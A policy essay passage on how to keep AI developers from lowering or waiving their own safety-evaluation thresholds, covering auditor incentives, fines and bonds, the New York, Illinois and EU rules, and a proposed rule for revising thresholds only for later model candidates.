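An outside evaluator hired by the developer has a financial incentive to be lenient. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from a client and expects to keep that client for five more years. If a critical report would halve those expected earnings, writing one would cost the auditor $2.5 million. A ban on paying for favourable results wouldn't remove this incentive, because the auditor would lose future fees, while the fee for the current audit would be the same whatever the report said.

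A developer can also benefit from shopping around even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five evaluators have thresholds that average 90%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The most lenient of the five would have a threshold of about 84% on average, which is low enough for the quick system to pass. This is the same selection effect that inflates the best of several noisy scores. A regulator could prevent it by assigning evaluators for fixed terms and paying them from a levy on all developers. If developers still choose their own evaluators, they could at least disclose every evaluator they approached.

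Dave and colleagues used their simulated market to study what happens when an evaluator earns money from the companies it evaluates. In the paid version, developers could buy extra submissions and keep their best score. Those that paid also learned early how the evaluator would score new benchmarks.

In 30 pairs of runs where every actor followed fixed rules, the market was slightly more concentrated with paid evaluation, though the difference could be due to chance. In two pairs where language models made the strategic decisions, it was less concentrated. Dave and colleagues had also expected customers to move towards developers that invest in safety, but the language-model runs did not show this. One developer, Apex, gained about 8 percentage points of market share while the share of its budget spent on safety fell by about 2 points. The gap between published scores and users' satisfaction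 widened slightly in both pairs, as they had predicted.

Two pairs of runs can at most suggest the direction of an effect, as the researchers acknowledge. The simulation also leaves out the two problems described above. Its evaluator sells access but never softens a verdict to keep a client, and developers can't shop around because there is only one evaluator.

### Fines and bonds

A penalty can bind a developer that makes its own decisions. In the example, accepting the quick system is worth 0.25 and sending it back is worth 0.15, so a penalty of just over 0.10 would make the evaluator keep to its threshold if it were sure to have to pay. If the chance of paying is only 50%, the penalty must be just over 0.20. If a safe release is worth $1 billion to the developer, these penalties are just over $100 million and $200 million.

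Fines under current state law are much smaller. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million when a large developer first violates its own safety framework, and up to $3 million for each later violation. The law defines a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, which is more than $1 million a day. An earlier version set the maximums at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, but even those would be too low in this example.

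A developer could instead post a bond, a deposit that it loses if it releases a model that missed the threshold. The developer can make the bond large enough to deter a release, and nobody needs to sue to collect it. But someone independent has to decide whether the developer broke the rule, and the money must not go to a cause the developer would have funded anyway. A large bond also gives the developer a reason to avoid finding out that a model has failed. And if the release is valuable enough, the developer may go ahead with it and lose the deposit.

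### What the law requires

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The European Union has the AI Act and a supporting code of practice for general-purpose models.

| Arrangement | Who can lower the threshold? | What does it cost them? | Would outsiders see it? | Who chooses the evaluator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
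| Developer's own policy | Developer | Reputation | If they compare versions | Developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developer | A published justification | Within 30 days, if the change is material | Developer |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | Developer | A published justification | Within 30 days, if the change is material | Developer, within limits |
| EU AI Act and code | Developer, but the European Commission can intervene | Possible fines or loss of the market | The Commission can investigate | Developer or Commission |

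As of December 2026, the New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force. New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July, and it is also due to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. But the Illinois duties that matter most here, to follow a framework and hire an auditor, start only in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

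The RAISE Act and the Senate-passed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* impose nearly the same main requirement. A developer must explain how it defines thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how it acts on the results, and then do what it has described. The developer chooses the thresholds and can rewrite them, but it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days of making a material change.

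Neither text requires the developer to wait before using the new version. A developer whose model misses a threshold could lower the threshold and release the model the same day, then publish its reasons four weeks later. It would have to summarise its risk assessments at release, and it couldn't claim to have met the old threshold, because both texts prohibit materially false or misleading statements about compliance. But it wouldn't have to publish a marked-up copy of the changes.

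These laws make a threshold binding until the developer changes it. That is better than a purely voluntary policy, which a developer could ignore without rewriting it. But the laws also give developers a reason to avoid specific promises, because a vague one, such as a promise to consider appropriate safeguards, is almost impossible to break.

In 2025, New York's legislature passed a stronger bill that would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that the developer itself judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. The replacement text dropped that prohibition. It also dropped the requirement to publish a safety plan before releasing a model, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

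Illinois also requires a yearly audit. The auditor must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the developer, and its pay can't depend on the result. It sees unredacted documents and reports any material departure from the law's requirements, including the duty to follow the framework. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. A developer that secretly ignored its threshold would therefore run a real risk of exposure.

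But the developer chooses the auditor and decides whether to hire it again. The auditor also checks compliance with a framework the developer wrote, and doesn't have to judge whether the framework's thresholds are strict enough. A developer that lowered a threshold and published its reasons on time could pass the audit.

Developers can't easily avoid these laws by moving. New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard.

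The EU has stronger powers. Under the AI Act of 2024, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, well above the $200 million penalty in the example. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these enforcement powers.

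Developers write their own thresholds under the EU's code of practice, which they can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes a passage of the code that requires measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. Under METR's template, which draws mainly on the code, a developer goes ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. The Commission can reject that judgement, which it cannot do under a voluntary policy.

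### Promises made in September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that breaks it risks only its reputation and its standing with the government.

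Earlier that month, Dario Amodei had committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI developer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

Embedded evaluators could see failed attempts, discarded results and changes to a threshold as they happen. Whether they can bind the developer depends on their contracts. If they can refuse a release, the developer can't waive the threshold on its own. If they can only publish objections, they can embarrass the developer for waiving it. If they can do neither, outsiders may never learn what they saw. It also matters who chooses the evaluators and whether the developer can remove them.

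### The case against rigid binding

A threshold that nobody can change will sometimes block a good model. The test may be faulty, or researchers may learn that a supposed danger is smaller than they thought. Suppose that in the earlier example four developers in five would work carefully even without a binding threshold. Binding then improves one system in five by 0.5, an average gain of 0.1 per release. But each time a faulty threshold sends back a careful system, the delay causes a loss of 0.6. If that happens in more than one release in six, binding does more harm than good. If the evaluator could correct such a mistake with a retest, losing only 0.1, binding would be worthwhile even if most thresholds were faulty.

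Rivals are a harder problem. Suppose a developer holds back a system at 85% confidence, and its users switch to a 75% system from a rival that isn't bound by the threshold. The public then gets −0.25 instead of the 0.25 it would have gotten from the first system. This is a good argument for a law that binds every developer, and perhaps for reconsidering a threshold that only one developer applies.

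### Revising the rule for the next candidate

These objections are reasons to allow revisions, but a revision doesn't have to help the candidate that has just failed. A workable rule might be:

- The developer registers each candidate before its main training begins. The tests, thresholds and consequences in force on that date apply to it and to every repaired version of it.
- The developer may loosen a threshold for candidates it registers later, after a public notice period. It may tighten one immediately.
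- If someone claims that a test is faulty, an independent reviewer who doesn't know the candidate's score decides. If the claim is right, the result is void and the candidate takes a corrected test of the same standard. A void result never counts as a pass.
- Any change to this rule needs the same notice.

The notice period discourages a developer from loosening the threshold and then presenting the failed candidate as a new one. In the example, approving the quick system is worth 0.25, so the trick stops being worthwhile once the developer loses more than that by waiting. If it loses 0.6 over 50 days, roughly the gap between OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 and its release of GPT-6.2, the notice period would have to last at least 21 days. A regulator should probably choose a longer one, because developers lose less from some delays.

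Under this rule, Anthropic could not have applied its May 2025 security edit to Claude Opus 4, which it released eight days later. If GPT-6.2 was a repaired version of GPT-6.1, it would have had to meet the threshold that GPT-6.1 missed.

The rule would fail most easily in how it defines a new candidate. One developer's models share data, code and staff, and a developer could retrain a failed model from an early checkpoint and call the result new. A definition based on the base model would catch many of these cases, but a rich developer could train another base model with the same fault.

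The rule would also do little to stop a developer from loosening a threshold before registering a candidate it expects to fail. Anthropic similarly gave up its pause pledge before any model had publicly triggered it. The rule would at least force developers to decide earlier, when they know less about which models a looser threshold will benefit.

An emergency such as a wave of cyberattacks might justify releasing a model that failed its test to a few defenders. Someone outside the company should make that decision, set an end date for the release, and publicly report it as an exception rather than a pass. But outside officials can also come under pressure, and frequent exceptions would lead developers to expect more of them.

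The last weakness is enforcement. A developer in New York could write this rule into its framework, and the law would require the developer to follow it, but the developer could also delete the rule and apply the new framework immediately. To prevent that, the legislature would have to require by law that a weaker framework apply only to models whose training begins after the developer publishes it.
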